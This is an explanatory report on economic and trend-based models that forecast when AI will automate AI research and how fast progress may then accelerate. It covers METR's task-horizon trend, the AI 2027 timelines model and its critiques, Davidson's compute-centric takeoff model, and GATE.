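# How quantitative models of AI research automation weigh agent autonomy, compute and ideas

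## What the models forecast and the inputs they share

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers: writing and debugging code, running experiments, and deciding what to try next. AI already does a good deal of this work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Economists and forecasters have built mathematical models to estimate when AI will do nearly all of this work and how much faster AI will then improve.

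The models describe the same few companies and use much of the same data, yet their forecasts differ by years. This is partly because each treats a different input as the *binding constraint*, meaning the input whose shortage limits progress, so that more of the others helps little. If research is limited by a lack of AI agents that can work for weeks without supervision, the trend to extrapolate is the length of task that agents can finish. If it is limited by chips, the supply of chips matters most. If good ideas are running out, neither better agents nor more chips will help for long.

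### A date and a speed

The models produce two kinds of forecast, a date at which AI automates research and a speed of progress afterwards.

In December 2025 the forecasting group AI Futures (2025) compared forecasts from several models. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which works from the compute needed to train a sufficiently capable AI, originally gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence. With newer data on compute and software, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from the research institute Epoch AI, gives 2034. AI Futures' own earlier model, made for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and its replacement gives 2032. Thomas Kwa forecasts 99% automation of AI research and development in around 2032 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates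 AI systems.

Some of this spread arises because the models forecast different milestones, so two models could predict the same progress over the next ten years and still give different dates. In the AI Futures Model, an *automated coder* can replace an AI developer's entire coding staff but may still be poor at choosing what to research. General intelligence is a much more demanding milestone.

A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with compute and human labor fixed. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if returns to research stay where past data put them and no other bottleneck appears. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that today's systems fall short of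 self-sustaining acceleration. It would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and the actual figure since the arrival of coding agents is around 9%. The two results are compatible because Chan and colleagues assume that AI already does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues measure a period in which people still do a lot of it. Both calculations are rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% is rising.

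A model can forecast when automation will arrive without forecasting how fast research will progress. Kwa claims only to forecast dates, and some models of speed assume full automation from the start. But the two are connected, because partial automation speeds up research and so brings full automation closer. When AI Futures rebuilt its model, its forecast for full coding automation moved about three to five years later, in significant part because the new version has smaller speedups before that point.

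### Once round the loop

Most of the models contain some version of the same loop, which Cunningham and colleagues draw as a graph. Human and AI labor and compute for experiments produce better software. Better software and compute for training produce more capable AI, which then supplies more research labor.

The amount of labor AI could supply depends on *inference compute*, the compute used to run trained models, in this case as research agents. Chan and colleagues estimate this labor for OpenAI, which can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, a model writes about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues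 say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It also holds only if the agents match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

Whether agents match expert researchers depends partly on their *autonomy*, the ability to finish long tasks without human help. Twenty million agents that can stay on task for only an afternoon would help a lot with short jobs but little with a three-month project. Several models measure autonomy by the *task horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human needs for the task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the horizon of frontier models on METR's suite of software and research tasks has doubled every four to seven months. Other models instead use the share of research tasks that AI can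 do.

Neither measure gives the *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises research output or speed. An uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing which output it refers to. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures, none of which measures how much faster AI research as a whole is going. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a self-reported gain of about 4 times.

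Human and AI researchers both need *experiment compute* to test their ideas. How much they learn from each experiment depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. AI Futures treats taste separately from coding because better taste lets researchers learn more from the same chips. Automated coding gets experiments written sooner, but further speedups help less and less once experiments have to wait for chips.

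Public numbers on how companies divide their compute are poor, and better ones would help. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a press report that put OpenAI's spending on research compute that year at a third of its spending on training compute. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since the 90% includes every training run that did not feed directly into a released product. There is no published figure for the share of compute used for inference in research, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

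All this work raises *software efficiency*, which measures how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed capability than in a base year. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on its basic text-prediction task fell by a factor of 700. Nearly every forecast depends on the general rate of improvement, but estimates of it vary widely, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the scale of the models and how much of the development process the estimate covers.

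The next input is *training compute*, the compute used to train the final model. Multiplying it by software efficiency gives *effective compute*, the usual proxy for how capable the resulting AI will be. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so if software efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold a year. The multiplication assumes that doubling the chips is worth as much as doubling the efficiency. Tadepalli uses "effective compute" differently, as do Whitfill and Wu. They apply it to efficiency times *inference* compute, which measures how much AI labor a company can run rather than how good its best model is.

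The new AI model contributes to further research in two ways. It can do tasks that its predecessor could not, and if the software gains also reduce the compute needed to run models, more copies fit on the same chips. Kwa's model assumes that training and running AI models become more efficient at the same rate, which simplifies the analysis but may not be true.

Three factors fall outside this loop. The first is data, which also contributes to AI capability, and which AI Futures assumes keeps pace with algorithms. The second is the length of training runs, which can last three months or more no matter how skilled the researchers are. The third is the money that capable AI earns, which pays for more chips. GATE includes this economic loop, but many of the other models leave it out.

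### How fast ideas get harder to find

The step from research effort to better software has its own equation, and most of the models use it in some form:

dS/dt = R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency and dS/dt the rate at which it rises. R is research effort, which combines labor and experiment compute. (Many papers write A for S, and put a constant in front to set the units.)

The exponent λ captures the loss from working in parallel. With λ = 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. With λ = 0.5, it produces them only 1.4 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, R^λ / S^β. If effort stays constant and β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate. With β = 0.5, each doubling cuts it to 71% of what it was.

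Tadepalli gives examples of why β should be above zero. AI researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data scraped from the web and corrected the balance between model size and amount of data, and they can't make those gains again. Steady growth therefore needs ever more research effort, and how much more depends on the ratio λ/β. This ratio, called the *returns to research effort* or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

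The equation comes from macroeconomics. Growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research sector would make an economy grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialized countries contradicted this. He proposed a modified model in which long-run growth depends on, among other things, the growth rate of the population. If ideas keep getting harder to find, an economy needs more and more researchers to keep growing.

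Human populations grow by at most a percent or two a year. AI labor is part of R and grows with S, so each improvement in software adds to the effort behind the next one. The models differ on whether that addition outweighs β, which depends on how well AI labor can substitute for inputs that do not grow with it.

### Replacing one input with another

To combine labor and compute into a single R, modelers mostly use a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With L for labor, K for experiment compute and equal weights on the two, it is:

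R = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ is not very intuitive, so economists convert it into the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, just as ten drivers with one truck can move only one truckload. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, here the square root of L times K, in which extra labor always helps but by less and less. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other.

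Suppose that AI multiplies research labor by ten while experiment compute stays where it was. Starting from L = K = 1, research effort becomes:

| σ | ρ | Labor × 10 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers would get only twice as much done as the original staff. At σ = 2 there is no limit, and ten times as many researchers would get more than four times as much done. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every trend in AI capability and still reach opposite views on an intelligence explosion because they assume different values of σ.

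When σ is just below 1, adding labor alone can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, but the ceiling is high. In the AI Futures Model the median ρ between labor and compute is −0.15, so σ is about 0.87. At equal weights, the ceiling is then roughly a hundred times the starting effort, and tenfold labor multiplies effort by 2.9, compared with 3.2 at σ = 1. METR's note uses σ = 1 on the ground that the ratio of labor to compute shifts only 10- to 100-fold over the years in question, too little to affect the results much. That seems fair for a tenfold shift, but the difference is no longer negligible for a hundredfold shift, which multiplies effort by 6.8 at σ = 0.87 and by 10 at σ = 1.

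The weights also matter, and equal weights overstate labor's contribution. Kwa guesses that labor has between 0.12 and 0.35 of the total weight. With those weights and σ = 1, ten times the labor yields only 1.3 to 2.2 times the research effort.

### Amdahl's law

Substitution also matters between the tasks that make up research. Brilliant code does not make up for an experiment that nobody designed. If tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0 again, now between tasks), the gain from automating some of them follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. When a share f of the work becomes nearly instant, the whole goes faster by a factor of

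speedup = 1/(1−f)

If AI takes over half of a project of 100 working days, 50 days remain and the speedup is 2. When the automated share, f, is 0.9, ten days remain and the speedup is 10. At f = 0.99 the speedup is 100, so going from 90% to 99% multiplies speed by as much as going from nothing to 90% did. Until f reaches 1, the tasks left to humans limit the speedup.

The assumption that AI does its share of the work nearly instantly is a strong one. If AI does its 90% of the work only ten times faster than people did, the project takes 19 days instead of ten, and the speedup falls from 10 to 5.3.

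Kwa builds his model on this law. He puts f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which multiplies research labor by 1.33 to 2. His milestone of 99% automation would multiply labor by 100, but with his labor weights of 0.12 to 0.35 and no additional compute, research effort would be multiplied by only 1.7 to 5. Most of his simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, because in them automation continues past 99% while compute and the human workforce keep growing.

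## METR's horizon trend and the AI 2027 timelines model

The simplest forecasts of research automation extend the trend in the task horizon until it reaches the length of a serious research project. They use none of the equations above and have no separate terms for chips or ideas, so the date they predict depends only on autonomy. METR publishes the trend, and *AI 2027* starts from it but adds a large probability that the trend curves upward.

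### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, which METR calls a time horizon. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

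P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h · 4^(−1/k). In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Its k was therefore about 0.8.

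A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day, so an engineer who knows the code might need much less time for the same job.

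### How fast horizons double

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6× |
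| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17× |

The 196.5-day doubling time combines METR's new results with its old results for models from before 2023, which it did not rerun. Changing the task suite alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mostly because the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023.

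Later estimates of the doubling time cluster around four months, close to the figure since 2023. Growth between individual models has sometimes been faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. About a month before the Opus 4.6 result, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. She recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 got most of the way to 15 hours.

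In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that would shift a forecast by about five months. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend's slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

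Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so any trend that begins with it includes this easy stretch and may overstate how fast agents will progress on long tasks. However, the 3.6 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 all took place above that range, so the easy stretch can't explain the recent pace.

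The bigger difficulty is at the top of the scale, where METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. As models succeed at nearly every task in the suite, there are few failures from which to estimate where their success rate falls to 50%, so analysis choices matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical setting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

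In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations. These include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still improved exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. This matters for the forecasts because the old suite consists mainly of well-specified tasks that a program can score, whereas designing an evaluation is closer to what researchers do.

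### From twelve hours to a work-year

Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours in February 2026, is a reasonable starting point because it is still within the suite's reliable range. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, takes 167 hours as a skilled worker's month and 2,000 hours as a year. The distance to each is a logarithm:

log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings

log₂(2000/12) = 7.4 doublings

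Multiplying the number of doublings left to a target horizon by the doubling time gives the time remaining, and so a date. If Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, as GPT-5's was, its 80% horizon was about 2.2 hours, and each target takes 2.5 more doublings to reach at 80% reliability than at 50%.

| Finish line | Doublings | At 89 days | At four months | At 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
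| Work-month, 50% | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| Work-year, 50% | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| Work-month, 80% | 6.3 | August 2027 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| Work-year, 80% | 9.8 | June 2028 | May 2029 | May 2031 |

The forecast date for automating research depends about as much on the task length required as on how fast task horizons grow. If horizons double every four months, requiring work-year tasks instead of work-month tasks delays the date by 14 months. Keeping the work-month threshold but using the slowest growth rate instead of the fastest delays it by 13 months. Requiring 80% success adds another 7 to 16 months, depending on the growth rate. METR's data don't determine what task length and success rate would amount to automating research.

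The size of the reliability penalty is also uncertain. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, which would make its success rate decay exponentially with task length. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 1.6 doublings below it, compared with 2.5 for GPT-5. For 99% reliability, GPT-5's fitted curve implies a horizon of about half a minute, eight doublings below its 50% horizon. That estimate is unreliable, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. But eight doublings take 2.7 years at four months each, so a forecaster who thinks unsupervised research needs 99% reliability should expect much later dates than those in the table.

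### What calendar time stands in for

The fitted trend has one explanatory variable, the release date:

log₂ h = a + t/D

D is the doubling time, t is now the release date, and a sets the starting level. Companies improved AI models by buying more chips, hiring more researchers and finding better methods, and all of these grew together over the period of the fit. The release date stands in for all of them, so the trend holds only while they keep growing as they did before.

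Suppose that horizons double every four months until January 2027, and then the growth rate of all the inputs halves. If horizons respond in proportion, each later doubling takes eight months, and the 50% horizon reaches a work-year in February 2030 instead of July 2028. If the inputs instead start growing twice as fast, it reaches a work-year in October 2027. METR's chart can't show which will happen, or how much of the past trend came from compute and how much from software, which matters if only one of them slows.

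The trend could slow down or speed up. Some of the acceleration since 2024 may come from companies moving compute into reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models improve by trial and error, and the share of compute that goes to it can't keep rising forever. But AI itself may now be adding to the inputs behind the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week investigation. According to the summary in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October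 2026 to AI.

If METR is right, the inputs are no longer growing in their old proportions, and a straight line through earlier data will underestimate progress. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique of horizon forecasts, Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

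### Horizons on companies' own research

Naam mainly objects that the benchmark tasks are too clean. On real research tasks inside AI companies, he puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate for the newest models are 41 and 33 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take about 20 months at four months each. The dates in the table could therefore be well over a year too early even if the slope is right.

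OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a check on the slope of the horizon trend. It reports that from March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was therefore still only around two hours in October. But agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half that length in March, so the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Interpolating between the two groups of tasks gives roughly 1.5 to 2.3 doublings, or one every three to five months.

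That is about the same slope as METR's, but it starts from a much lower level. Naam disagrees about the slope because he looks at 80% success, and he finds that OpenAI's horizon at that level grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Both findings could be true if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are eliminating mistakes on short ones. The choice of reliability level would then change the slope as well as the distance, whereas METR expects horizons at every reliability level to follow a similar trend.

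### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, is a more elaborate version of the same extrapolation. It forecasts when the leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply (in the model, 30 times as fast and at one-thirtieth of the cost). A superhuman coder need not have research taste.

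The model's first method, time-horizon-extension, runs many simulations. Each one draws a required horizon and a doubling time from probability distributions, then extends METR's trend until it reaches the required horizon. The simulations also let AI speed up research, starting from a factor of 1.1. A second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from performance on AI research benchmarks and estimates how long the remaining steps to a superhuman coder will take. The forecasts assume no large catastrophes, no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no major disruption to supply chains.

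The most controversial choice is the shape of the curve. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, while under *superexponential* growth each doubling is faster than the last, even without any help from AI in the research. The original AI 2027 model assigned superexponential growth a 45% probability.

The mathematics is simple. If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, then n doublings take

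T = D · (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

With q below 1, this sum has a limit. For D = 4 months and q = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With Opus 4.6 again as the starting point, these values would bring forward the date of a 50% horizon of one work-month by only two months, from May to March 2027, because reaching it takes too few doublings for the doubling time to shrink much. They would bring the work-year forward by eight months, from July 2028 to November 2027. Curvature therefore matters most to forecasters who require a horizon of many years.

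### The argument over superexponential growth

AI Futures Project argues that if an AI will someday outperform humans at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity in finite time, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. In a post on the meaning of horizons, AI Futures Project also pointed out that people's ability seems not to depend much on task length. For example, a programmer who can write short programs can also write long ones. If AI is acquiring the same general skills, such as planning and noticing its own mistakes, then each doubling of the horizon should require fewer new skills than the last.

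A physicist who commented on AI Futures Project's blog rejected the first argument, because a superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than any person could achieve in a lifetime, which is finite. A 40-year career is 80,000 hours of work, 12.7 doublings from Opus 4.6's horizon. An ordinary exponential with four-month doublings would get there in the spring of 2030. This objection seems correct, so the definition of the goal alone can't establish that the trend will bend away from an exponential. The objection doesn't affect the argument from skills, but that argument is a claim about how AI learns, and someone could just as well guess that projects of several months require abilities that shorter ones never test.

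*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) argued that the case for superexponential growth is conceptually weak, that the model leaves out important variables, and that even its "exponential" case is not exponential, because research speedups bend that curve too. AI Futures had already released an updated model with somewhat later dates, but titotal held that most of the objections still applied.

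Critics tested the superexponential simulations by changing the starting horizon from 4 hours to 15 milliseconds, and the forecasts were still surprisingly similar. The formula above explains why. With D = 4 months and q = 0.9, starting at 15 milliseconds instead of 4 hours delays the work-month by 20 months, compared with more than six and a half years under exponential growth. If a model is meant to extrapolate from current ability, its forecasts should depend heavily on whether current AI can manage 4 hours or 15 milliseconds. The model's authors conceded that this behavior was probably wrong. They said they would have given strong superexponential growth a much lower probability if horizons had been shorter, so they had in effect tuned the curve to the present starting point.

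In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project still called superexponential growth plausible, but agreed that without it a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 becomes significantly less likely. The team also defended publishing a flawed model, saying that this shows where a forecast comes from and lets people like titotal find the mistakes. It added that some of the criticisms were useful in building the next model, which was substantially restructured and gave later dates.

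The data since then don't settle the matter. METR found that an exponential fits its results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time. When GPT-5 came out with a 25-minute horizon at 80%, a commenter in tdo's thread took it as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose superexponential curve showed 4 hours by the end of 2025. That prediction missed only narrowly, since Naam's version of METR's chart has Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026. An exponential with a short doubling time could have produced the same jump, and METR's change of task suite probably contributed to it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* claims that superexponential growth is well under way on software tasks where an agent can test its own work and keep fixing it. On such tasks a bad decision does little harm, because the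 agent finds it later. An agent can't test its choice of research direction this way, and models were weakest at making such choices in METR's November evaluations.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has returned to something like his original date. In November 2026 he wrote that the intelligence explosion will apparently happen "in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes this remark alongside other warnings. According to the article, METR's report on Anthropic is the most influential new evidence behind this alarm. That report concerns how much AI speeds up research, which a horizon trend that depends only on the date cannot represent.

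## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE

Compute-based models predict AI progress from the chips, training runs and software that companies buy and improve, rather than from release dates. They estimate how large a training run must be to produce an AI that can do all the mental work people do, and then how soon anyone could do a run that large. Unlike the horizon trend, they can also include the feedback from AI doing part of the research.

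AI Futures traces the approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based forecasts on how many operations per second a human brain performs. In 1988 Moravec predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted AGI for the late 2020s.

### The training requirement

Running a program as large as a brain takes much less compute than training one. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative AI, using "biological anchors" from the human brain and evolution. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic) per second, or about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. Cotra's central estimate for training was far higher, about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, with several orders of magnitude of uncertainty on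 either side. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) builds the Full Takeoff Model on Cotra's distribution. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily do about 100% of cognitive tasks. His median estimate is that training it with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP, meaning that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI given that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it.

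The compute requirement is a trillion times what a brain computes in 30 years. That factor is a guess about how much less efficiently 2020 algorithms learn than people do, and nobody has measured it. Davidson ranks it as the most important parameter for the speed of the transition. When he reran his simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

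### The effective FLOP gap

AI would have large economic effects well before it could do everything. Davidson places the start of these effects at the point where AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, which could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The *effective FLOP gap* is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 100% of these tasks to that needed for 20%. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

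His evidence for this number is indirect. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest only one or two, but they don't account for AI being much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. The difficulty of handing over part of a job also points to a narrower gap, since an AI may need to be nearly good enough for the whole job before anyone uses it.

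The model then converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. At the best-guess values, 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP for 100%, and the share rises continuously in between. If it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, an AI trained with 10³⁴ FLOP can do 60%.

### How growth rates add

Davidson splits effective compute in the largest training run into three factors:

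effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to time gives

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

where g is a continuous growth rate. Yearly multiples multiply, while orders of magnitude per year add, so the latter are easier to work with.

Suppose that training compute, which is the product of the last two factors, grows fivefold a year, and that software efficiency triples. Fivefold growth is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and threefold growth is 0.48, for a total of 1.18. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude then takes

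4 / 1.18 = 3.4 years

without any help from AI in the research.

Davidson's own rates were much lower. He expected the largest run to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year once investors "wake up" to AI's potential, slowing to 0.4 when companies could no longer increase the fraction of the world's AI chips they used for a single run. A simple calculation with these rates gives about eight years to cross the gap. The full model, which includes further delays, gives about twelve years without automation.

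### What the feedback does

In the full model, partial automation shortens those twelve years to about five. AI takes over tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, where higher output pays for larger training runs. All three terms of the growth equation therefore rise as AI crosses the gap.

How much a given share of automation helps depends on how well plentiful AI work can make up for the tasks left to people. If AI takes over half of all tasks and merely keeps up with the people doing the rest, total output doubles, as under Amdahl's law. But AI can run in far more copies than there are workers, and if tasks can partly replace each other, the extra copies raise output further. With unlimited AI labor on a share f of the tasks, the maximum gain is

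gain = (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson's best guess for σ is 0.67. GATE, described below, uses 0.61.

| Share automated | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.61 (GATE) | σ = 0.67 (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 5.8× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 34× | 64× |

Davidson assigns a fixed share of tasks to physical capital, which neither people nor AI can replace. This limits how much their combined work can achieve. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional capital would multiply hardware research progress by about 100 and world output by only about six. In software research, compute for experiments plays the role of capital.

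In the earlier example, the feedback has most of its effect in the second half of the gap. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and software growth speeds up in line with Amdahl's law from its starting rate at 20% automation, the gap takes 2.2 years to cross instead of 3.4. The first hundredfold increase in effective compute takes 1.5 years, only slightly less than the 1.7 it would take without feedback, but the second takes 0.7. This calculation leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas and the limits on experiment compute, which would slow progress, as well as AI's effects on chips and spending, which would speed it up.

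Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varying parameters. The median time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. This is shorter than his best guess of five years, partly because he discarded parameter values that implied AI would have automated more by 2023 than it had. Discarding them lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He then adjusted the results by hand for factors outside the model and kept three years as his median. He expected superintelligence to follow AGI, probably in less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software by more than ten.

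### The forecast of 2023 and its revision

The simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, with a 10% chance by 2029 and 20% by 2032. Davidson's single best-guess run gave 2044. AI Futures reports the original forecast as 2040. The difference may come from an optional feature of the model that lets an AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Davidson says that including it brings the best guess forward by about five years.

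Growth since then has been faster than Davidson assumed. He assumed software would double every 2.5 years, which he called conservative, while tripling every year means doubling every 7.6 months. The largest training run he mentions used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude short of 10³⁶. A company would reach 10³⁶ in 2046 at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, roughly his average without automation, and in 2033 at 1.18. The change in growth rates alone therefore explains most of the shift to the updated date, which AI Futures puts in the late 2020s or early 2030s, without any new evidence that 10³⁶ is the right target.

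### GATE

Davidson admits that his model makes "hacky assumptions" about investment, which jumps when AI can automate about 6% of tasks. *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), replaces this jump with "endogenous" investment, which the model calculates as part of the economy instead of taking as given.

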